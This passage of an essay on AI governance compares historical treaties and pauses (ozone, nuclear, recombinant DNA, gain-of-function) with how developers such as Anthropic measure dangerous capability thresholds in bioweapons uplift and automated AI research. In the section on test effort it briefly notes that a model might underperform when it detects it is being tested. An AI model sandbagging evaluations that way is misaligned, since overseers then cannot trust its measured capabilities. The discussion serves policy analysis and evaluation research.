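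The delegates who began negotiating in December 1986 therefore had little proof to go on. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and that the available readings of ultraviolet light at the ground had gone down. Most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly.

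The delegates did have a forecast from Albritton and other scientists. If CFC emissions kept growing by 3 percent a year, the world would lose about 10 percent of its ozone in less than 75 years. If countries froze emissions, the loss would average no more than about 2 percent, but it would reach 4 percent at the latitude of Madrid and as much as 7 percent at that of Oslo. Only a substantial cut would keep the northern losses within the range of natural variation.

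This did not convince everyone in Washington. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2024) show that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies reopened the scientific question early in 1987, when the talks were already under way. In May, President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, whose members had started out sceptical, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 990,000 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. They found that a further 30 percent cut also looked worthwhile. In June, Reagan sided with the State Department against Hodel. With a ratio of 100 to 1, an official who gave the science only a one in ten chance of being right could still have expected the first cut's benefits to be ten times its costs.

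American companies also had a reason to want a treaty. The State Department expected that if the talks failed, the courts would make the Environmental Protection Agency restrict CFCs at home, which would hurt American producers but not their foreign rivals. An alliance of about 500 producers and users had accepted international controls in September 1986. European companies held out longer. Benedick's team once came across an official European negotiating instruction on a French chemical company's letterhead.

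Governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987. The original terms, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), froze CFC consumption at its 1986 level, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Each country reported its own figures, without outside inspection, and the negotiators left a later meeting to decide how to treat members that broke the rules. They scheduled scientific reviews from 1990. After a review, a two-thirds majority could tighten the cuts for every member if it represented at least half of the members' consumption.

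The Antarctic hole probably made delegates more anxious to reach a deal, but the forecasts, which left it out, are enough to account for the size of the cuts. Benedick maintained that the delegates deliberately ignored the hole because no theory could explain it, and the policy scholar Edward Parson found that all the records fit this claim. Grevsmühl and Briday (2023), in *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy*, argue that the hole swayed the delegates anyway. NASA's brightly coloured maps of it reached newspapers and television from late 1985, and Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired the international ozone assessment, showed them informally to delegates. One delegate compared the effect to a jury hearing testimony that the judge then strikes from the record. This evidence comes partly from participants' later recollections, and Grevsmühl and Briday concede that nobody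 can quantify the public pressure.

Countries signed the Montreal Protocol just before the proof arrived. During the final talks, scientists were flying a research aircraft into the Antarctic ozone hole, and their measurements tied the ozone loss to chlorine. The preliminary findings came out two weeks after the signing. David Fahey, who took part, called the result a "smoking gun plot" in E&E News' *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*. In March 1988 an international panel reported that CFCs and related chemicals were to blame for the collapse over Antarctica, and that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The models behind the treaty had underestimated the ozone loss.

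Governments responded in 1990 by agreeing to phase out CFCs altogether, and the amended form of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets the limit for industrialised countries at zero from 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Substitutes made this affordable. Falkner (2005) describes how chemical companies that had once opposed controls competed to sell replacements, and four months after the signing several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for them in Washington. Benedick credited the treaty for this, because it assured companies that the CFC market would shrink and that research into alternatives would be profitable. World production of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 80,000 in 2006, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

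This is nearly the reverse of what Anthropic hoped for, which was a clear danger first and agreement afterward. It is closer to what Karnofsky wanted, since governments agreed early on a modest measure and a procedure for strengthening it. They were also lucky that cheating leaves traces in the air. Later measurements of those traces pointed to illegal production of one CFC in China.

Nobody had foreseen the threshold at which the ozone hole formed. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled, from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion, with no visible effect on the ozone layer before the collapse began. Governments that had waited for clear evidence of the threshold would have had it only after the damage had started.

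### The bomb: a plain danger and no treaty

Nobody in 1946 disputed what an atomic bomb could do. That March, a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the materials for making bombs and run the dangerous plants. The committee argued that a ban resting only on inspection and "police-like methods" offered no prospect of security, as quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*.

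Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June, adding a provision that violators would face certain punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and considering controls afterwards. Only the United States had any to give up. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the next six months as a debate in name only. In December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

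Papers from Stalin's files suggest that better drafting would not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts how a scientific adviser complained in October 1946 that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. Stalin soon approved a proposal for international inspection, but he kept going with the crash bomb programme he had launched in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and had understood that Truman would not either. The Americans were sending their armies home and wanted the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe.

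In terms of the five steps, the capability existed, and everyone had seen its effects and believed in them. Agreement failed because the bomb's destructive power was also the reason to want one. A government that built no bombs while its rival did would be worse off than before, so seeing the danger more clearly gave each side more reason to build.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that radical schemes for control can win broad support when people face an existential danger, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". Stalin's sudden interest in inspection seems to be an example. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, put more weight on fairness. They argue that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to lock in American dominance, and that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation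 Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

### Agreements after a scare

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to encode, send and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. It was cheap, it didn't require either side to give up weapons, and it needed no inspectors because each side would notice if the other stopped answering. A US-China channel for AI incidents would have much the same advantages.

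Banning nuclear tests was harder. A test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, and the Soviet government regarded them as spies. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes how the Soviets offered at most two or three inspections and the Americans wanted more. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban that excluded underground tests. That removed the need for inspections, and the negotiators finished in 12 days, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts.

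The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation links the treaty to the crisis, after which the two leaders began exchanging private letters about a test ban. The crisis probably did contribute, but it may only have hastened a deal whose terms were already available. ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, notes that the Western powers had long favoured this narrower ban as a fallback, and people had worried about fallout since the 1950s.

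The Limited Test Ban Treaty covered the tests that countries could easily detect, and it did much less to limit the arms race. Underground testing increased afterwards, as EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes, and France and China did not sign. AI developers could end up with a similar bargain if they agreed to safeguards on the models they release, which outsiders can test, but not on the models they use internally.

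The fastest treaties in this history followed the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing until 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the accident, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify the states at risk, directly or through the agency, as soon as it has an accident that could send significant radiation across its borders, and to give the accident's time, place and nature. The other covers emergency help. The notification rules took effect in October.

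Delegates could start from guidelines on reporting such accidents that the IAEA had published the year before. Reporting also costs less than running reactors safely, and neighbouring countries' radiation detectors could reveal a large accident that a government tried to conceal. Even so, governments did not make it compulsory to report accidents with nuclear weapons. They did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, without inspections or penalties. A warning incident can evidently produce a duty to share information within months, at least when somebody has already prepared a draft, but expensive changes in how people run the technology may take much longer.

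### Biology: pausing on a hypothesis

In 1974, molecular biologists held back from some experiments before anyone had fallen ill and without knowing whether anyone would. They had learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. That July, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried its members, such as putting DNA from tumour viruses into bacteria.

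About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to its estimated risk. For the riskier experiments, this meant more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab. They also ruled out a few experiments for the time being. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the laboratories it funded, and it later relaxed them as experience suggested the risks were smaller than feared.

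Asilomar is good evidence that experts can agree to act on a hypothetical risk, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The pause delayed most researchers by only some months. Many of them depended on the same few public funders, who could enforce the rules by withholding grants, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was starting a large secret programme to use the new techniques in such weapons, even though it had signed a treaty that banned them.

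Scientists have had much more trouble agreeing about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said the work would help with vaccines and show which wild strains to watch. Critics feared that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic.

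The two sides disagreed widely on how likely that was. In 2014 the public health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Fouchier, using different assumptions about laboratory precautions, put the expected frequency at less than once in 33 billion years.

The response was a series of voluntary or national pauses. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt, which they extended to about a year. The US government stopped funding new work of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014, then resumed funding in December 2017 with a special review of each project. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this type. None of the American measures could stop a foreign laboratory with its own funding.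 As with AI misuse, safety here depends on the least careful participant, so pauses that cover only some laboratories leave much of the risk in place.

### What the cases can support

| Case | How clear the danger was | Cost of the safeguards | Ease of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1987 | Forecast but unproven | Modest, then falling | Fairly easy | Treaty, later much stricter |
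| Atomic weapons, 1946 | Plain | Very high | Hard | No agreement |
| Hotline, 1963 | Plain | Very low | Easy | Agreement in eight months |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | Plain | Moderate, since tests could move underground | Easy | Treaty without France and China |
| Underground nuclear tests, 1963 | Less plain, with little fallout | High | Hard without inspectors | Left out of the treaty |
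| Reporting nuclear accidents, 1986 | Plain | Low | Fairly easy | Convention in five months |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Hypothetical | Low | Fairly easy through funders | Voluntary, then national rules |
| Making viruses more dangerous, from 2012 | Disputed | Disputed | Hard in other countries | Voluntary or national pauses |

In these cases, agreement was more closely associated with low cost and easy checking than with clear danger. But someone else might fill in several cells of the table differently, especially the costs. The cost of limiting CFCs, for example, looks lower now than it did to European chemical companies in 1986. The cases also don't show whether cost or ease of checking mattered more, because the safeguards that cost most were also hard to check. And the table includes only famous cases, so it would leave out a danger that alarmed a few experts, drew no response and then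 came to nothing.

Eight cases picked in this way cannot be used to estimate the odds of agreement on AI, but they can rule out some sweeping claims. The failure of the Baruch Plan shows that governments do not always cooperate once a danger is plain, and the Montreal Protocol shows that they sometimes cooperate before a danger is proven.

Scholars dispute how much of this history applies to AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case and found the same objections recurring. These are that AI is a general-purpose technology, is mostly in private hands, and changes quickly, that software is harder to detect than uranium, and that nothing has yet produced a consensus about the risk like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because it is useful to learn why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

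The disagreement is sharpest over institutions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, with their legal duties and technical inspections, as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds no political appetite for an agency as elaborate as the IAEA, and notes that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an agency at all. Both could be right, since the best design may still have no government willing to back it. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker's argument that checking compliance could be reduced to a scale nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments focus on AI chips and develop the methods early. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and once somebody has copied a model's weights, controlling the chips that trained it may not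 help much.

Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and Toby Ord, another of the scholars in Hatz's review, expects the main ideas behind advanced AI to leak at a similar rate. In his view, a leading developer would then have rivals close behind it, and little time for safety research if it had put that work off until the end. A company that waited until its model crossed a threshold before it started persuading others would also have little time to do so.

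*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The test ban fits this pattern because countries could still test underground. The prospects for agreement may therefore depend largely on what a capability threshold requires. Filters against misuse and a duty to report incidents let a country keep its models, so they resemble the less demanding agreements of 1963 and 1986. A halt to developing a model with great military value would be closer to what Baruch asked of Stalin.

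## Measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold

A dangerous ability in an AI model leaves no trace until somebody uses it, so developers have to infer it from tests. They begin with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how, and work out which ability an AI model would need to make that harm possible. Then they test the model on a safe stand-in for that ability (a proxy), while trying to draw out its best performance. Finally, somebody has to judge what the results mean. A mistake at any stage can cause a false alarm or cause developers to miss a real crossing.

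### From a threat to a test score

In the main biological threat model in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), an individual or small group with modest resources tries to make a known pathogen and consults the AI dozens of times over weeks or months. Anthropic left out nuclear and radiological weapons because it thought the main obstacle was getting the materials, which an AI adviser can do little to help with.

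Even perfect tests will give misleading results if the threat model is wrong. Novices who want a bioweapon may fail mainly because they lack materials, in which case a model could cross a threshold for giving good advice while adding little danger. Or the likelier attacker may be a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step, which tests on novices could miss. Anthropic has a separate threshold for well-funded teams that develop novel weapons, which it revised in May 2026 to cover models that can replace the few experts such a team would need. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called this a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one.

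The next choice is which ability to look for, and how much of it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, a model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use one. Someone still has to decide how much help counts as significant. Developers can also choose the wrong ability. Anthropic's 2023 threshold for autonomous behaviour, which included the worm-writing task, was meant to trigger stronger safeguards. A year later Anthropic concluded that such abilities would not require them, so crossing the threshold would have been a false alarm. Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing.

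For Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, the most realistic proxy was a planning trial. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only the internet, and others had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, giving the internet group 25 percent and the Claude group 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had set the threshold for its stronger ASL-3 safeguards at 2.8 times, so the model fell short. But the Claude group's score had a margin of 13 points either way, and that range included 70 percent, the score needed to reach the threshold.

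Other results for the same model were mixed. Everyone in the trial made critical errors. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned Opus 4 over three days. They thought it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it too made errors that would stop many attackers.

A high score on a proxy test may be a false alarm, because writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. Proxy tests can also understate how much a model helps. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who attempted a hard virology task received the key published paper at the start, whether or not they had AI. This probably shrank the measured benefit, since AI could have helped them find that paper.

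Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its trial because a determined attacker might get around them, and in 2024 it began requiring its testers to match the effort it expects from an adversary. An attacker with better tools or more patience might still get more out of the model, and a model might underperform if it detects that it is being tested. But skilled testers may also get answers that no novice would. Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer was an early attempt to allow for some of this uncertainty, but the company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise one.

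### Why a pass proves so little

Quick knowledge tests have lost most of their value, as a simple calculation shows. Before testing, an evaluator might think there is a 10 percent chance that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. A model with this ability would pass a biology quiz, say, 99 percent of the time. A model without it would still pass 80 percent of the time, because knowing the answers is much more common than being a good guide. Failing the quiz would lower the evaluator's estimate to about 0.6 percent, but passing would raise it only to about 12 percent.

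The numbers are invented, but real quizzes have the same asymmetry. Claude models now pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can no longer use the results to argue that the risk is low, but the results don't show that it is high either. Anthropic calls this the zone of ambiguity.

Harder tests narrow the zone, but even strong results are difficult to translate into an estimate of real danger. Anthropic gave several reasons for this, none of which another quiz would address. It does not know how skilled the attackers would be. Experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, meaning the practical skill people pick up by working in a laboratory. Testers also have to use proxies, because nobody can responsibly test the real thing.

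### Novices in a laboratory

To get better evidence, Anthropic supported "an extensive wet-lab trial", which it did not name. This was probably the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded, helped fund that trial.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for an eight-week study in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants got safety training, a four-hour introduction to using AI and a well-stocked laboratory, but no instructions for the work itself.

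The five tasks together approximated the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The main outcome was how many participants completed all of the middle three. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

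The AI group did better on some lesser measures. In that group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, although this difference could be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

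This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that those models were safe. The researchers designed the trial assuming that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish the three main tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. More practised users might also have got more help from the models, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did not require.

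The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. They got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, when Anthropic was selling Opus 4.6. The laboratory work took eight weeks and publication another six months, so some of this delay is avoidable. But even immediate publication would have left regulators with little evidence about the models released during those eight weeks.

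### Safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic had to decide on safeguards for Opus 4 before any of this evidence existed. It was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them in May 2025 without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. It concluded that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, whose users had scored 1.7 times as high as the internet group in the planning trial, did not need them.

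Two rivals took similar positions that summer. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for weapons risks, which Google sets below the threshold.

Applying safeguards when danger cannot be ruled out makes sense for protecting the public, because Anthropic found that it could do so at a reasonable cost and the harm they might prevent is enormous. But "we cannot rule it out" is a poor argument for persuading others. A company could truthfully say it whether it put the chance of danger at 5 percent or 60. A legislator who hears it learns little about how likely an attack is, or what result would have led the company to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic acknowledged that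 its internal uncertainty had weakened its case to outsiders.

Applying safeguards as a precaution also reduces the incentive to keep measuring. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 safeguards for every model of similar or greater general ability, and it reserves the expensive planning trial for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. Its February 2026 report therefore relied on Opus 4's score to assess Opus 4.6. This is reasonable for a company that only needs to choose its own safeguards, but a government that wants to know how dangerous the newest models are may get less evidence as models get stronger.

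Safeguards that a company says are in place may not be working. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had not run on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, according to a summary on the investor site Webull. In the report disclosing the lapse, Anthropic rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. In February it had rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible."

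### When AI speeds up AI research

Automated AI research may be easier to measure, because developers can observe it in their own offices. The danger is that AI systems help build better AI systems, which do the same in turn, until progress is too fast for anyone to manage the other risks. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's August report on the most acute version, in which effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten billionfold in a year. Anthropic intends its threshold to give warning well before this happens.

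Deciding what should count as a warning has taken several attempts. From March 2025 Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up progress. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced both with a single threshold, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, identifies this as Anthropic's earlier working definition of the higher threshold.

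Anthropic dropped the lower threshold just as it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed it. It had decided that a score below 0.6 on a set of internal research tasks would show that a model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic still judged that the model was not equivalent, partly because none of the 16 staff it surveyed thought it could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

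METR (2026) reviewed this reasoning in May and agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR objected that the survey was too small, that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, and that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could replace the researchers. It accepted the conclusion mainly because of newer evidence, including its own tests.

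"Two years in one" sounds exact, but it leaves open which kind of progress counts and how much of the acceleration has to come from AI. Anthropic revised the wording in April and again in July. A crossing now happens if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also happens if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that meets three conditions:

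- The pace is double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has sustained, over at least three model generations, without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. If two years of such progress happened in one, effective compute would grow 81-fold, still far below the thousandfold growth at which the acute danger begins.

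The July revision also settled whether AI crosses the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in research. Suppose AI research gets harder, so that progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI tools make up the difference. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this does not count as a crossing, because progress might continue at the same rate. The choice is defensible, but it means that AI could be doing much of the research before anyone declares a crossing. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

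Anthropic's August report, which covered models up to 15 July, put the acceleration at less than double. On a test of diagnosing problems that the company's researchers had faced, the best internal model solved 62.8 percent. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

METR then saw the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private figures. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

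METR published a wider study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration (figures set out in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) opened with the simpler finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as last year. With a threshold at 2, the range matters more than the central estimate because it includes values on both sides of the threshold, which creates another zone of ambiguity, this time about Anthropic's own work.

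Anthropic nevertheless announced a few days later, on 10 November, that it had met the threshold. It made the announcement in a filing for its planned sale of shares, on the basis of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to declare the threshold met based on what it expects.

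Zinner explains that relying on expectations lets a developer decide in time, because benchmarks improve only after the research behind a new model is finished. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had in the past recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast, because companies want to keep such early evidence private. Anthropic removed its forecasts for future models from METR's published study, along with most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

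Outside testers may not be able to fill the gap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that public models' abilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure.

### What it costs to declare a crossing

Under Anthropic's policy before 2026, crossing one of the higher thresholds could have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's own reasons for rewriting the policy was that these requirements gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

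This incentive matters even if everyone is honest. A developer might lose $1 billion by delaying a model and $5 billion if the model caused a disaster. Considering only its own losses, it should delay if the chance of disaster is above 20 percent. If the disaster would cost the public $100 billion, society benefits from a delay when the chance is above about 1 percent. When the evidence fits any figure from 2 to 30 percent, staff who want to release the model can settle on 10 percent in good faith, and nobody can prove them wrong.

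The 2026 policy greatly reduced what Anthropic must do after declaring that a model has crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic now commits to pursue certain security, monitoring and testing goals and to publish reports on them, with outside review. The policy recommends the more demanding safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic will not promise to follow them alone. Nine months after the change, it declared a crossing. The old consequences may have discouraged candour, but there are other explanations. The evidence of acceleration had grown stronger, and a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it leaves important facts out of its prospectus.

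Some of the incentive remains. Anthropic has promised that if it has or will soon have a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can avoid that delay by concluding that a competitor is close behind. The argument is now about the company's lead rather than the model's abilities, and outsiders may find the lead just as hard to check.

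Mowshowitz would like companies to honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems harmless, because otherwise they will find reasons to move the thresholds whenever they become inconvenient. But Mowshowitz accepts that companies that can never relax a rule will avoid adopting strict ones. It might be better for someone other than the company to declare that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. METR's reviews are a start, but METR depends on the developer for access and cannot publish everything it sees.

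### Limits on risk instead of capability

A regulator could set a limit on the chance of harm rather than on what a model can do. It might require, for example, that a model add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. One advantage is that the limit would take safeguards into account, so a very capable model with excellent filters could meet it while a weaker model with poorly protected weights might not. What developers must do to meet the limit would also change as defences improved or the number of attackers grew. The regulator would also have to state how much risk it was willing to accept, whereas a threshold such as 2.8 times a control group's score leaves that judgement unstated.

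Since the 1970s, nuclear regulators have assessed accident risk by breaking an accident down into smaller failures, estimating how likely each one is, and combining the results. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain why this method transfers badly to AI. Engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI model operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody has listed. There are also few past AI disasters from which to calculate frequencies, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated estimates instead. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but specialists have not agreed on what that is.

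A rough estimate for bioweapons shows how uncertainty grows when uncertain figures are multiplied. Suppose that between 0.1 and 10 groups a year would seriously try to use a given model to make a pathogen, that each has a 1 to 30 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, and that the model's help then raises its chance of success by between 0.1 and 10 percentage points. Multiplying the low figures gives one extra attack every million years, while multiplying the high ones gives roughly one every three years. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per year falls well within this range, so the developer and its critics could use the same estimate to reach opposite conclusions about whether the model exceeds the limit. A similar dispute arose over how likely flu experiments were to start a pandemic.

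The exercise can still be useful because it shows which uncertainties better testing could reduce. Laboratory trials can narrow estimates of how much a model helps, and attempts to break the filters can narrow estimates of the chance of getting past them, but no test of a model can show how many people want to make a pathogen.

Anthropic's risk reports are a compromise between the two approaches. They take safeguards into account and rate the overall risk, but with a phrase such as "very low" or "low" rather than a number. On automated research, Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its staff had no consensus on a specific likelihood. In August, it rated misalignment risk "low". Mowshowitz would have put it closer to "medium", and observed that the terms have no strict definitions. A government would have no way to compare one company's "low" with another's.

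## Why the same evidence leaves people disagreeing

Better tests would settle some arguments about AI risk, but people can still draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. On 9 September 2026, AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced a resignation from Anthropic over fears that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reported a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days that followed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and now co-chair of his science and technology council, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Both sides accepted that Coxon had resigned, but they disagreed about whether the resignation was evidence of danger or of a political campaign.

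### Acting too early and acting too late

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government may entrench measures that don't work if it acts early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits for conclusive evidence.

People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about which mistake is worse. An official who thinks that ignoring a real danger is nine times as bad as acting on a false one should act once the chance of danger passes 10 percent. One who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should wait until it passes 50 percent. If a new test persuaded both that the chance was 30 percent, the first would want safeguards at once and the second would want to wait.

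California had an argument of this kind in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill to make AI developers write and follow safety plans. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, wrote that critics of the bill called for "evidence-based policy", often implying that laws should not address catastrophic risks until somebody had shown they were real. Transformer conceded that nobody had yet seen an AI help an amateur make a bioweapon, but replied that ideally nobody ever would, so a rule adopted only after a catastrophe had proved the danger would come too late. It recommended if-then commitments as a compromise, but these do little to persuade critics who doubt that a dangerous capability would lead to actual harm.

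### AI as a normal technology

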